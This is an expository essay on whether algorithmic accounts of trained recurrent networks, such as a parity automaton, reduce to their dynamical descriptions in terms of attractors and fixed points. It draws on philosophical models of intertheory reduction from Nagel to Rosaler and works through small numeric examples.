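# Reduction between algorithmic and dynamical descriptions of neural networks

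## Two descriptions of the same trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody chooses the final values by hand, the trained network comes with no explanation of how it produces its outputs. Researchers who want to explain this have two well-developed vocabularies. They can describe the network as a dynamical system, in which a point moves through a space of possible internal values under a fixed rule. Or they can describe it as running an algorithm, a procedure that operates on a few variables or discrete states by stated rules. People apply both vocabularies to the same networks, and it is not obvious how the two accounts are related. One possibility, which philosophers of science would call a reduction, is that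 the algorithmic account follows from the dynamical one once someone specifies which terms in the two accounts correspond.

### A point moving through state space

The relation is easiest to study in a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries some numbers over from each step to the next. Two equations describe it:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = g(h_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, y_t is the output, and h_t is the hidden state, a list of the activations of the network's internal units. The update f turns the old state and the new input into the next state, and the readout g turns a state into an output. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) write the simplest version of the update as h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b). This multiplies the old state and the new input by tables of weights, W_h and W_x, adds the constants b,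 and applies a simple function σ to each resulting number. Inputs up to step t can affect later states and outputs only through h_t. This makes h_t a state in the sense used in dynamical systems theory, where the state and the present input together determine what happens next.

The hidden state of a network with 100 hidden units is a list of 100 numbers, or one point in a 100-dimensional space. The state space is the set of all such points. As the network reads a sequence, its state follows a path through this space, called a trajectory.

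Suppose a network has a single hidden unit with the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t). The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the state space is a line segment. If the input stays at zero and the state starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, then 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles near 0.96. That value is a fixed point because the update leaves it unchanged. It is stable because the state returns to it after a small displacement. There is another stable fixed point near −0.96. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because even a tiny displacement makes the state move away toward one of the other two.

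The two stable points are attractors, which are sets of states that nearby trajectories converge towards. Each has a basin of attraction, the region from which trajectories end up there. The positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers form the other, with zero as the border. If an input of −3 arrives while the state is at 0.96, the state jumps to about −0.80, which is in the negative basin. When the input returns to zero, the state settles at −0.96.

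A network with more units can also have saddle points, which attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, note that the states flowing into a saddle often form the boundary between two basins, as zero does on the line.

"Neural network dynamics" can also refer to how the weights change during training. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, call this the dynamics *of* a network and distinguish it from the dynamics *on* a network, the flow of data while the weights stay fixed. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) takes the changing weights as its dynamical system, and notes that the relevant states depend on what the researcher wants to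 explain. When the question is whether a trained network runs an algorithm, the relevant states are the activations.

### A machine with two states

In the streaming parity task, a network reads a stream of zeros and ones, and at every step it must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. This is about the simplest problem for which a network needs something like an algorithm. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses the task to study how algorithms arise in training.

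A finite automaton can solve the parity task. It has finitely many states, including a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol, and an output for each state. Parity needs only two states, *even*, which outputs 0, and *odd*, which outputs 1. The machine starts in *even*, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays where it is when it reads a 0. Given the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, it passes through *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd* and outputs 1, 1, 0, 1. If *even* is written as 0 and *odd* as 1, the new state is the old state plus the input, modulo 2.

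The two-state automaton works for streams of every length, so it is an attractive candidate for describing the networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained on short streams and that still gave correct outputs on very long ones. Other procedures would give the same outputs. A program could count all the ones and check whether the total is divisible by two. A four-state machine could count the ones modulo four and output 1 when the count is one or three. The four-state machine is redundant, but a network could still implement it. So even a perfect score on the task does not determine which algorithm a network uses.

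### Weights, dynamics and algorithm

Knowing a network's equations, knowing its dynamics, and knowing what algorithm it runs are three separate things, though it is easy to assume that each follows from the one before. Researchers obtain these kinds of knowledge in quite different ways.

Researchers have the network's weights and equations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how unusual this is for an empirical science. A researcher can compute the output for any input and alter any internal value to arbitrary precision, and may still not understand the network. Van Rossem and Saxe call the parameters "a complete but poor representation". The representation is poor partly because it is redundant. Reordering the hidden units along with their connections changes the tables of weights but not the function the network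 computes. A network of 100 hidden units allows about 10^158 such reorderings.

The dynamical description follows from the equations, but researchers still have to derive it. A pocket calculator is enough for the one-unit network. For a network with hundreds of units, they generally search for fixed points numerically, with a technique that Al Mubasher and Awad trace to David Sussillo and Omri Barak. The technique holds the input constant and defines q(h) = ½‖f(h, x) − h‖², half the squared distance that the state h would move in one step. A fixed point is a state where q is zero, so researchers minimise q and look at where the minimisation ends.

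They then compute the Jacobian at each fixed point, which is the matrix of how strongly each number in the next state depends on each number in the current one. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink per step. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point is stable; if some are smaller and some larger, it is a saddle. In the one-unit example, the eigenvalue is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at each attractor. This linear description holds only near the fixed point, and only if no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1, a condition that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues take from the Hartman–Grobman theorem.

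Such a search can miss fixed points because it returns only those that the minimisation reaches. Analysts usually also count "slow points", where the state barely moves, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) does. Finding the borders of the basins takes a further calculation, even when the network's equations are known. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) presents an algorithm for one class of networks that starts from a saddle and traces backwards the states that flow into it. Its first test was on a two-dimensional map whose fixed points have exact formulas.

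Knowing the task is also not enough to predict a network's dynamics. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained recurrent networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven classes. Earlier work on text classification suggested that the networks' states would spread over six dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. In networks with 20 hidden units, two common designs needed four dimensions to account for 95% of the variance, and a third, the LSTM, needed five. The number and type of fixed points also varied with the design.

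Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks trained on the same task have widely different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This may be true of the solutions that ordinary training tends to find, but it is not true of every network that can do the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* presents networks that hold discrete items in memory without any fixed-point attractors.

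The algorithmic description is even harder to obtain. No standard equation can be solved to find the algorithm, so researchers usually propose a candidate and then test it. For example, several groups analysed small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, and disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned, though not about their weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction, and proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers the apparently different networks.

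A network's equations determine whether a given state is a fixed point, even when the answer is hard to work out. It is much less clear that there is always a definite answer about which algorithm a network runs, or that it runs only one.

### Marr's levels

Many researchers would sort these descriptions using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. In recommending the scheme for neural networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a cash register. The register computes addition. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, and its parts might be gears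 or silicon.

For parity, the task belongs to the computational level, and the two-state machine seems to belong to the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign the multiplication of activations by weights, and the chips that do it, to the implementation level. The attractors and basins are harder to place. They describe the activations of one particular network, which suggests the implementation level, but they also leave out most of the detail of the weights and show how the system gets from input to output, which suggests the algorithmic level. In biology, *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) makes the second choice, using dynamical systems theory to formalise the algorithmic level of how an embryo forms its patterns. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between these two levels, and Marr's taxonomy is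 not universally accepted.

A description of an algorithm can belong at the computational level too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) allows that discrete symbols may be useful for describing a network at that level even if the right algorithmic account involves no symbols. On that view, the parity automaton might accurately describe what a network approximates without explaining well how the network does it. The "universal abstract algorithm" for modular addition is, in its own paper's terms, a computational-level solution.

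Even if everyone agreed on which level each description belongs to, the relation between the descriptions would remain open. Each level corresponds to a kind of question, and assigning two descriptions to different levels does not show that one follows from the other. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* presented an earlier version of the scheme, with four levels that it called "nearly independent". It described how the problem and the available mechanisms influence the choice of algorithm, but that influence is not enough to derive one level's description from another's.

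*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a more exact account, in which each level is a coarse-graining of the one below, as when physicists group together all the arrangements of gas molecules that have the same temperature and pressure. The algorithmic level then groups together all the implementations that execute the same algorithm. This is probably the right kind of relation to look for, but we can form such a group only if we can already tell whether an implementation executes a given algorithm, which is the point in dispute for a trained network.

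### What a reduction would add

This matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. He et al. describe it as a bottom-up study of circuits, which are groups of connected internal features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it more strictly, requiring explanations to concern the network itself rather than the product built around it, refer to real components, trace the causal chain from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable.

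That definition doesn't require an algorithm, but researchers usually state their results as one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are "runnable", close enough to pseudocode that someone could turn them into a program. Another reason is that an algorithm can be short. The parity automaton fits into a sentence, whereas a simple recurrent network with 100 hidden units has 10,000 weights in its recurrent connections alone. The same algorithm can also apply to networks with different weights, and experimenters can try to locate and change its named variables.

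The weights, though, already determine every output for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a network's properties supervene on the low-level mathematical facts, meaning that the properties cannot differ unless those facts differ. This implies that the weights settle whether a network realises the two-state parity machine or the four-state one, if anything does. But supervenience does not help us find out which machine it is, so a reduction of the algorithm to the dynamics may still have something to contribute.

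A reduction would have to derive the facts about the algorithm from the facts about the dynamics. This would be useful in practice because each run shows what the network does on only one stream, and no number of runs covers streams of every length. A derivation of the even–odd rule from the way the state moves would either cover every length or show where the rule fails. For instance, the state might drift slowly towards the border of a basin and cross it after some thousands of steps.

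A successful derivation would also separate two claims that test scores cannot. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. The two-state and four-state machines are equally faithful in behaviour to any network that solves parity. A sceptic can reply that the network's changing state causes all of its behaviour, that the algorithm is only a convenient label for that changing state, and that a derivation would therefore show little more than that the label fits.

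Whichever side is right, the automaton and the network cannot be compared directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely the intermediate activations that an explanation gives match the network's. The parity automaton gives no activations, only the states *even* and *odd*, while each state of the network is a list of a hundred numbers. Someone has to specify which points in the network's state space count as *even*, and neither the weights nor the automaton contains that information.

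## What it means for one theory to reduce to another

Physicists have long worked across a similar gap between thermodynamics and molecular mechanics. Thermodynamics has laws about temperature, a term that molecular mechanics lacks, yet physicists derive gas laws from the behaviour of molecules. Philosophers of science disagree about what such a derivation establishes and what kind of statement connects the terms of the two theories. Below, B stands for the base theory and R for the theory that reduces to it.

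### Nagel: deriving the laws themselves

The classic account comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains, a reduction is a deductive argument that has the laws of R as its conclusion. It must meet two conditions. Connectability requires a bridge law for any term that occurs in R but not in B. Derivability requires the laws of R to follow logically from B, the bridge laws and some auxiliary assumptions about the circumstances:

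B + bridge laws + auxiliary assumptions ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. If R has no terms of its own, the argument needs no bridge laws.

The ideal gas law is a good example. It relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a gas of N molecules by pV = NkT, where k is a constant. Suppose the molecules bounce off the walls of a box without losing energy. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall at speed u reverses its momentum, a change of 2mu. If the box has length L, the molecule returns after a time 2L/u, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mu²/L. Adding up the forces from all the molecules, and assuming that they move equally in all directions, gives pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, where ⟨E⟩ is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. This result uses only mechanics, and the bridge law ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT connects it to temperature. Substituting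 the bridge law gives pV = NkT.

Nagel left open what kind of statement a bridge law is. It could be a convention, a decision to use the word "temperature" for a certain amount of molecular energy. It could also state a correlation between two distinct quantities that always rise and fall together, or an identity, meaning that there is one quantity with two names. People can adopt a convention without discovering anything, and Nagel held that in any non-trivial reduction the bridge laws are hypotheses that experiments can support or refute. A correlation can be tested in this way, but it leaves unexplained why the two quantities go together, a question that doesn't arise if they are identical. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar thought light was a case of identity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as denying that physicists merely correlate light waves with electromagnetic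 waves, "for they *are* electromagnetic waves". Measurements alone can't decide between a correlation and an identity, because both predict the same readings.

A strict deduction is attractive because it preserves truth. Anyone who accepts B, the bridge laws and the auxiliary assumptions must also accept R. The deduction explains why R worked and justifies continuing to use it.

### Schaffner: deriving a corrected version

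R is often slightly false. One of Nagel's own examples was Galileo's law of falling bodies, which he treated as a consequence of Newton's theory. Galileo's law gives a body falling near the earth a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance to the earth's centre. It is about 0.003% lower at a height of 100 metres than on the ground, and about 3% lower at 100 kilometres. The smaller difference hardly matters in practice, but it means that Galileo's law contradicts Newton's theory and so cannot follow from it. Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions can include approximations.

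Kenneth Schaffner had already proposed a different repair in 1967, which was to change the conclusion of the argument. What physicists derive, on his account, is R*, a corrected version of R. He required the following:

- Each basic term of R* occurs in B, or a bridge law connects it with terms of B.
- R* follows logically from B and the bridge laws.
- R* predicts more accurately than R in almost all cases, and shows both why R was wrong and why it worked as well as it did.
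- R* is strongly analogous to R, for example because its numerical predictions are very close.

According to R*, a falling body's acceleration varies with the inverse square of its distance from the earth's centre. That distance barely changes over a short fall, which is why Galileo's law worked.

Much depends on how strong a "strong analogy" has to be, and Votsis and Schurz complain that Schaffner is "cagey" about this. In *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, Winther (2009) also finds an internal tension in the model, but still values it as an ideal that can guide scientists.

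In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed an account of reduction that avoids this difficulty by asking only for matching predictions. B must explain every observation that R explains, and must be able to predict more from less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is too weak, because without a link between the structures of the two theories, the truth of B gives no reason to rely on R. The two-state and four-state parity machines illustrate the problem, since they match in every output.

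### Hooker, the Churchlands and Bickle: building an image

Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and John Bickle again changed the conclusion of the deduction. Schaffner's R* can contain terms that belong only to R, in which case deriving it requires bridge laws. *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (Churchland, 1985) keeps the whole deduction in B's vocabulary. B, together with limiting assumptions and boundary conditions, implies a set of theorems called an image, and the reduction succeeds if this image has the same relevant structure as R.

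The gas law has an image of this kind. Mechanics yields pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ without using the concept of temperature. This formula matches pV = NkT, with (2/3)⟨E⟩ in place of kT. The bridge law now records which terms correspond after the deduction, instead of serving as a premise in it. A critic can fairly reply that this only moves the bridge law to a later step, since someone still has to say which terms correspond.

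Churchland calls the image "equipotent". McCauley explains in *Explanatory Pluralism and the Co-Evolution of Theories in Science* that the principles of B must explain and predict everything R did, and more, but the image need not copy every feature of R.

An image can be more or less faithful, so reducibility is a matter of degree. Churchland compares reduction with translation and writes that it "may be smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between" (quoted in Ronald Endicott's *Collapse of the New Wave*). According to McCauley's *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology* (1986), the degree depends on how many of R's important claims have counterparts in B and how easily they map. Bickle developed a version of this approach that compares the theories' models instead of their sentences. He later argued, in *Structuralist Contributions*, that no relation between theories fits reductionist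 work in molecular neuroscience very well, and that "intervene and track" describes it better.

### Smooth and loose reductions

A reduction derives from B a version of R's central laws, which may be Schaffner's R* or Churchland's image. The reduction is smooth if this version is almost the same as the original laws across the domain where people use R, and if each central term of R has the same counterpart in B throughout that domain. It is then reasonable to read the pairings as identities. The reduction is loose if B yields only an approximate or corrected version of the laws, often on a limited domain. Some of R's terms may then have a counterpart in only part of the domain, or none at all. If hardly any of the central laws have a counterpart, there is no reduction.

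Whether a law is "almost unchanged" depends on how much error is acceptable, which the theories don't specify. Galileo's law reduces smoothly to Newton's theory for someone who drops balls from towers and can ignore an error of 0.003%, but only loosely for someone who tracks objects falling from 100 kilometres. A claim that one theory reduces to another should therefore state the domain and the error it allows.

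"Loose" is not an established technical term, and the literature uses several related words. Churchland's "bumpy" covers anything that makes the translation awkward. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes Schaffner's account as "approximate reduction", which suggests laws that come out slightly different. "Partial" often means that some of R's claims reduce while others do not. All of these count as loose in the sense defined here, but they are different shortcomings. For example, a rule that is exact for short streams but fails for long ones differs from one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

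### Light, temperature and phlogiston

The reduction of optics to electromagnetism is close to the smooth end. Augustin-Jean Fresnel had worked out how much polarised light a surface reflects. For one direction of polarisation, the ratio of the reflected wave's size to the incoming wave's is sin(α − β)/sin(α + β), where α is the angle at which the light arrives and β the angle at which it continues inside the material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to derive a modified version of Fresnel's laws, and Schaffner took this as his model case. The general electromagnetic formula also includes the magnetic permeabilities of the two materials, and it gives Fresnel's result when these are equal, as they very nearly are for air and glass.

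Physicists thus kept Fresnel's formulas with a small correction, and Sklar's identity between light waves and electromagnetic waves still stands. But they dropped Fresnel's idea that light is a vibration in an ether filling all of space, and Churchland lists this ether among the things science has eliminated. So a reduction can be smooth for a theory's laws and main terms even when part of the accompanying picture turns out to be false.

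Temperature is a more mixed case. For a thin gas, the derivation of pV = NkT is very smooth. In a dense gas, molecules take up room and attract one another, so the law itself needs correcting. The bridge law also has a limited scope, because solids and radiation have temperatures too. Sklar argues that temperature is multiply realisable, meaning that different kinds of system can have it in different ways.

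The Second Law of thermodynamics needs a deeper correction. It states that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. According to mechanics, a decrease is extremely improbable but not impossible. If a box held only 100 molecules, all of them would be in its left half in about one of every 10^30 random snapshots. Physicists have tried to derive the law from the behaviour of molecules since Ludwig Boltzmann's time and have not finished. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations and judged them partially successful. Even so, McCauley points out that no one has suggested denying that temperatures are real. Temperature is identical to mean molecular energy only in a restricted class of systems, but the concept is still used well beyond them.

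The phlogiston theory of burning does not reduce to the chemistry that replaced it. Chemists in the eighteenth century thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Their successors found that burning things take up oxygen. Burning 24 grams of magnesium, for example, leaves about 40 grams of ash, because the metal has combined with 16 grams of oxygen. Some sentences of the old theory can be translated by replacing "loses phlogiston" with "gains oxygen". But its central claim was that a substance leaves the burning body, and no substance in the new chemistry does what phlogiston was supposed to do, so phlogiston cannot be identified with anything in the new theory. Chemists kept many of the old observations but dropped both phlogiston and the law that burning releases it.

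Chemists could still compare the two theories rationally. *Brainwork* (McCauley, 1993) recounts how Antoine Lavoisier answered Richard Kirwan's defence of phlogiston chapter by chapter, and how Kirwan soon accepted Lavoisier's theory.

### Successive theories and concurrent ones

In *Intertheoretic Reduction*, Churchland and Churchland draw a general account of reduction from historical cases and apply it to psychology and neurobiology. Paul Churchland had earlier reached a much more drastic conclusion about everyday psychology, which refers to beliefs and desires. He expected it to map so badly onto a finished neuroscience that it would be abandoned, as the theory of phlogiston was.

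McCauley's objection is that this treats two different relations as one. The theories of phlogiston and oxygen were successive theories at the same level. They gave incompatible accounts of burning, and chemists had to choose. Thermodynamics and the mechanics of molecules are concurrent theories at different levels, and physicists use both. Combining this distinction with the quality of the fit gives McCauley four cases:

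| | Theories map well | Theories map poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Successive, same level** | The new theory corrects the old one, which stays useful for calculation | The new theory soon eliminates the old one |
| **Concurrent, different levels** | The theories constrain each other, and the lower one can do some of the upper one's work | Scientists keep both, as different explanations of the same phenomena |

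McCauley claims that the history of science contains no case in which a theory at one level eliminated a theory at another. His explanation is that neuroscientists who study memory are trying to explain memory, not the psychologists' theory of it. If the two theories are hard to translate into each other, neuroscience cannot take over the psychologists' work, and their theory becomes harder to replace. He also cites transformational grammars in linguistics, which survived important counterevidence from experiments on how people process sentences. He criticized the models of Nagel and Schaffner on the same grounds, and later argued in *Enriching philosophical models of cross-scientific relations* that all-purpose models of reduction sacrifice precision for versatility.

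The Churchlands can reply that the fit between theories at different levels changes over time. Patricia Churchland describes such theories as co-evolving, each adjusting to progress in the other, so a bumpy relation today may be an early stage of a smooth one. They can also say that Paul Churchland's case never depended on poor fit alone. He argued that everyday psychology explains little about learning, sleep or mental illness and has made hardly any progress, and faults like these would count against a theory at any level.

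This reply seems fair as a defence of the scale, but accepting it means giving up the inference from a poor fit to elimination. The Churchlands themselves appear to have moved away from that inference. McCauley reports that they came to regard attempts to replace upper-level theories as futile, while still giving explanatory priority to the lower level. He also agrees with Paul Churchland that everyday psychology may disappear, but he expects its replacement to come from cognitive psychology, a rival at the same level.

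An algorithmic description of a trained network, such as an automaton, is concurrent with the dynamical description, not an outdated theory that the study of attractors will replace. McCauley's notion of a level doesn't fit this case perfectly, because he ranks sciences by the size and complexity of the things they study, and an automaton and a dynamical system can both describe the whole network. But his argument against automatic elimination depends mainly on the two descriptions being compatible answers to different questions, and they can be.

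A poor fit between an algorithmic and a dynamical description has several possible explanations. The algorithm may hold only approximately, or only for short inputs. The two descriptions may also sort the network's activity into categories that cut across each other. Weiskopf's *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience* discusses a possible example in the brain. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for events and for one's own life, but brain imaging found a common network of regions active during retrieval of all three. The three could be one kind of memory, or they could differ psychologically in a way that the anatomy does not reveal.

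Some proposed algorithms will still turn out to be wrong. When researchers disagree about which algorithm a modular-addition network has learned, they may be offering rival accounts at the same level, and evidence about the dynamics can help to eliminate one. A poor fit probably also counts more heavily against an algorithm than against a psychological theory, because psychologists have decades of their own experiments to draw on, whereas the case for a particular algorithm may rest mostly on the outputs of one network.

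### The modern defence of derivation

It remains to choose a standard for a good fit. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend Nagel's approach in a form that includes Schaffner's correction. They argue that the alleged difficulties either vanish on closer inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that do not refute the account. Their version has three steps:

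1. Use auxiliary assumptions and boundary conditions to derive B*, a restricted version of B.
2. Use bridge laws to derive R*, the corrected version of R, from B*.
3. Show that R* is strongly analogous to R.

The mismatch between Galileo and Newton is no longer an objection, because only R* has to be derived. Bridge laws become factual claims that scientists in the field propose and test, so a derivation can go ahead before anyone has settled whether the bridge laws state identities. Tešić (2019), in *Confirmation and the generalized Nagel–Schaffner model of reduction*, adds that the model is for theories whose domains largely overlap. This restriction partly answers McCauley's complaint about all-purpose models, and it suits two descriptions of one network. Sahotra Sarkar raises a more troublesome objection, that Nagel's model allows any auxiliary assumptions. With convenient enough assumptions,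 almost any theory would reduce to any other, so the assumptions need independent support.

The one-unit network with the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t) is simple enough that we can go through all the steps. Let R be a memory with two states, *up* and *down*. The input *set* puts it in *up*, *reset* puts it in *down*, and *hold* leaves its state unchanged.

To restrict the dynamics, suppose that the inputs are always 3, −3 or 0, and that the hidden state does not start at zero. The hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so an input of 3 makes 2h + 3 at least 1, and the next state is positive. Likewise, an input of −3 makes the next state negative. An input of 0 leaves the sign unchanged. These statements use only the vocabulary of the dynamics, and they are what Churchland would call an image. The bridge laws pair *up* with positive states, *down* with negative ones, and the three commands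 with 3, −3 and 0. The rules of the memory then follow exactly for streams of every length, so the reduction is smooth on this domain.

Suppose *hold* covers weak inputs as well as exact zeros. If the weak inputs stay below about 0.53 in size, a state that has settled at 0.96 remains positive, and the rule still follows from the dynamics. With a steady input of −0.6, the state stays positive for eleven steps and turns negative on the twelfth, so a test that stopped after ten steps would find no error. The reduction is loose for inputs of this strength because the *hold* rule is correct only for short runs. The point where the rule fails can be worked out from the dynamics but not from the two-state description.

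## Reduction as a map from network states to algorithm states

The derivation of the two-state memory used an update rule for the network, a transition rule for the memory, and a way of sorting hidden states into *up* and *down*. All three are mathematical functions, so comparing the two descriptions doesn't require writing either as a list of laws. Some philosophers have reformulated the account of reduction on this basis. They relate two models of the same system, and a function between the models' sets of states replaces the bridge laws.

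### From laws to models

Giunti's *Emulation, Reduction, and Emergence in Dynamical Systems* defines a dynamical system as a set of states with a rule that gives, for each length of time, the state that the system reaches from any starting state. Under this rule, the state doesn't change in zero time, and running the system for one period and then another leads to the same state as running it for the two periods combined. This definition is general enough to cover both equations of motion and Turing machines, the idealised computers with unlimited memory that mathematicians use to define computation. Algorithms and networks can therefore both count as dynamical systems.

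In Giunti's sense, one system emulates another if it exactly reproduces all of the other's dynamics. This requires a map that gives each state of the emulated system its own counterpart in the emulator. Whenever the emulated system moves from one state to another, the emulator must move from the first state's counterpart to the second's in some number of steps. Giunti proves that the emulator then contains an exact copy of the emulated system, built from the emulator's own states and transitions, and he considers this sufficient for a reduction.

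Giunti's example needs only three states per system. The emulator moves from x to y to z and stays there. The emulated system moves from either a or b to c and stays there. The map pairs a with x, b with y and c with z. In the emulated system, a and b merge although neither leads to the other, which never happens in the emulator. The reduced system therefore has a structural property that the reducing system lacks, and Giunti concludes that emergence and reduction are compatible.

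The example also shows that this definition is permissive about timing. The emulator passes through y, which stands for b, on its way from x to z, but the emulated system goes from a to c without visiting b. Someone who translated the emulator's state at every step would therefore report a move the emulated system never makes. Translating only every second state avoids this error, because the emulator is always in z after two steps, whatever state it starts in.

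A bigger difficulty for neural networks is that the map takes each algorithm state to a single point in the network's state space, and a network's hidden state might never return to exactly the same point. Rosaler objects in *Local Reduction in Physics* that requiring an exact, one-to-one map also rules out most realistic cases in physics. His "bridge map" runs in the other direction, from the detailed model to the simpler one. If the detailed model gives the position of every particle in a ball and the simpler one gives only the ball's centre of mass, the bridge map calculates the centre of mass from the particles. This map can be many-to-one, since many arrangements of particles share a centre of mass.

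### The commuting condition

Let F be a network's update, which takes a hidden state h and an input x to the next hidden state. Let G be the algorithm's transition rule, which takes an algorithm state and the same input to the next algorithm state. The bridging map π assigns an algorithm state to each hidden state. The algorithm fits the dynamics exactly if

π(F(h, x)) = G(π(h), x)

for every hidden state h and every input x. On the left, the network takes a step and π translates the result. On the right, π translates first and the algorithm takes the step. Mathematicians say that two operations commute when their order makes no difference, so this is the commuting condition. Rosaler states it for systems that evolve without a stream of inputs, and the x is an addition for recurrent networks.

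If the condition holds for every single step, the network's translated state matches the algorithm's state for input streams of any length. After two inputs, the network's translated state is π(F(F(h, x₁), x₂)). Applying the condition to the second step turns this into G(π(F(h, x₁)), x₂), and applying it to the first step gives G(G(π(h), x₁), x₂), which is the algorithm's state after the same two inputs. The same argument works for any number of steps, as long as the network stays in the set of states for which the condition holds.

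The network's output at h must also match the algorithm's output in state π(h). Without this requirement, a machine with only one state would satisfy the definition for every network, because π can send all hidden states to that one state and the commuting condition still holds.

The map π provides most of what Nagel's bridge laws provide, but it doesn't name the algorithm's states. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) separates the bridge map, a function between the state spaces, from the bridge rule, which assigns the simpler model's names to the values of that function. For example, if π is the sign of a hidden unit, the network determines the sign, but someone has to add the rule that positive states are called *even*.

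The origin of G also matters. Rosaler notes that several related accounts define the simpler dynamics as whatever the detailed dynamics produce after coarse-graining, while he specifies the two models independently. Both approaches make sense for networks. A researcher can propose the parity automaton because it solves the task and then look for a π that fits, or group the hidden states first and read off an automaton from the way the groups follow one another. Starting with the automaton risks finding no map, while starting with the groups will usually produce some automaton, though it may be uninteresting.

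### Parity with a single unit

A network with one hidden unit can satisfy the commuting condition for parity. Suppose an input of 0 sends the hidden state h to tanh(ah) and an input of 1 sends it to −tanh(ah), where a is a positive weight. Let π map positive states to *even* and negative states to *odd*, with h = 0 excluded. Since tanh keeps the sign of its argument, an input of 0 preserves the sign of h and an input of 1 reverses it. The parity automaton likewise keeps its state on 0 and switches between *even* and *odd* on 1, so the condition holds exactly for every positive a.

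In this hand-built unit, the input multiplies the state. A standard unit adds the input inside the tanh, so the next state either rises with h for both inputs or falls with h for both. Computing parity with the sign of h as the map requires the next state to rise with h for one input and fall with h for the other.

The input affects only the sign of h. The magnitude |h| becomes tanh(a|h|), so the weight a alone determines how the magnitude changes.

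With a = 2, the magnitude of the state settles at about 0.958, as in the earlier one-unit network at zero input. Starting from 0.3 with the input stream 1, 0, 1, 1, the state moves to −0.54, −0.79, 0.92 and −0.95, which π maps to *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd*. Near 0.958, each step shrinks a small error about sixfold, so an error of 0.01 falls to about 0.0003 after two steps. Once the network has settled, an error of 0.26 at every step never changes the sign, even if it is always in the worst direction.

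With a = 0.9, the magnitude can settle only at zero. If the state starts at 1, the same stream gives −0.72, −0.57, 0.47 and −0.40. The signs are right, and in exact arithmetic they stay right forever. But the magnitude falls below 0.1 at the sixteenth step and keeps shrinking by about a tenth per step, to roughly 0.00001 after a hundred steps. An error of 0.01 towards zero at every step makes the sign wrong at the eighteenth step.

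So two networks can satisfy the same exact condition with the same map, even though only one is a usable parity machine. Emulation distinguishes them. With a = 2, the points 0.958 and −0.958 form an exact copy of the automaton. With a = 0.9, no pair of points forms a copy, because the state shrinks and never returns to a point it has left. But emulation ignores every hidden state outside the chosen pair, and those states matter when there is noise.

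### Error, domain and horizon

Real cases need an approximate condition. Let h_t be the network's state after t inputs, and let s_t be the algorithm's state after the same inputs, starting from s_0 = π(h_0). The approximate condition is

d(π(h_t), s_t) ≤ ε, for all starting states in D, all input streams in I, and all t up to T.

Here d measures the distance between algorithm states, ε is the error bound, D is the domain of hidden states, I is the set of permitted streams, and T is the time horizon. This again follows Rosaler, with the set of streams added. His error bound is 2δ, where the simpler model tracks the real system to within δ. If the other model also stays within δ of the system, the two models can differ by up to 2δ.

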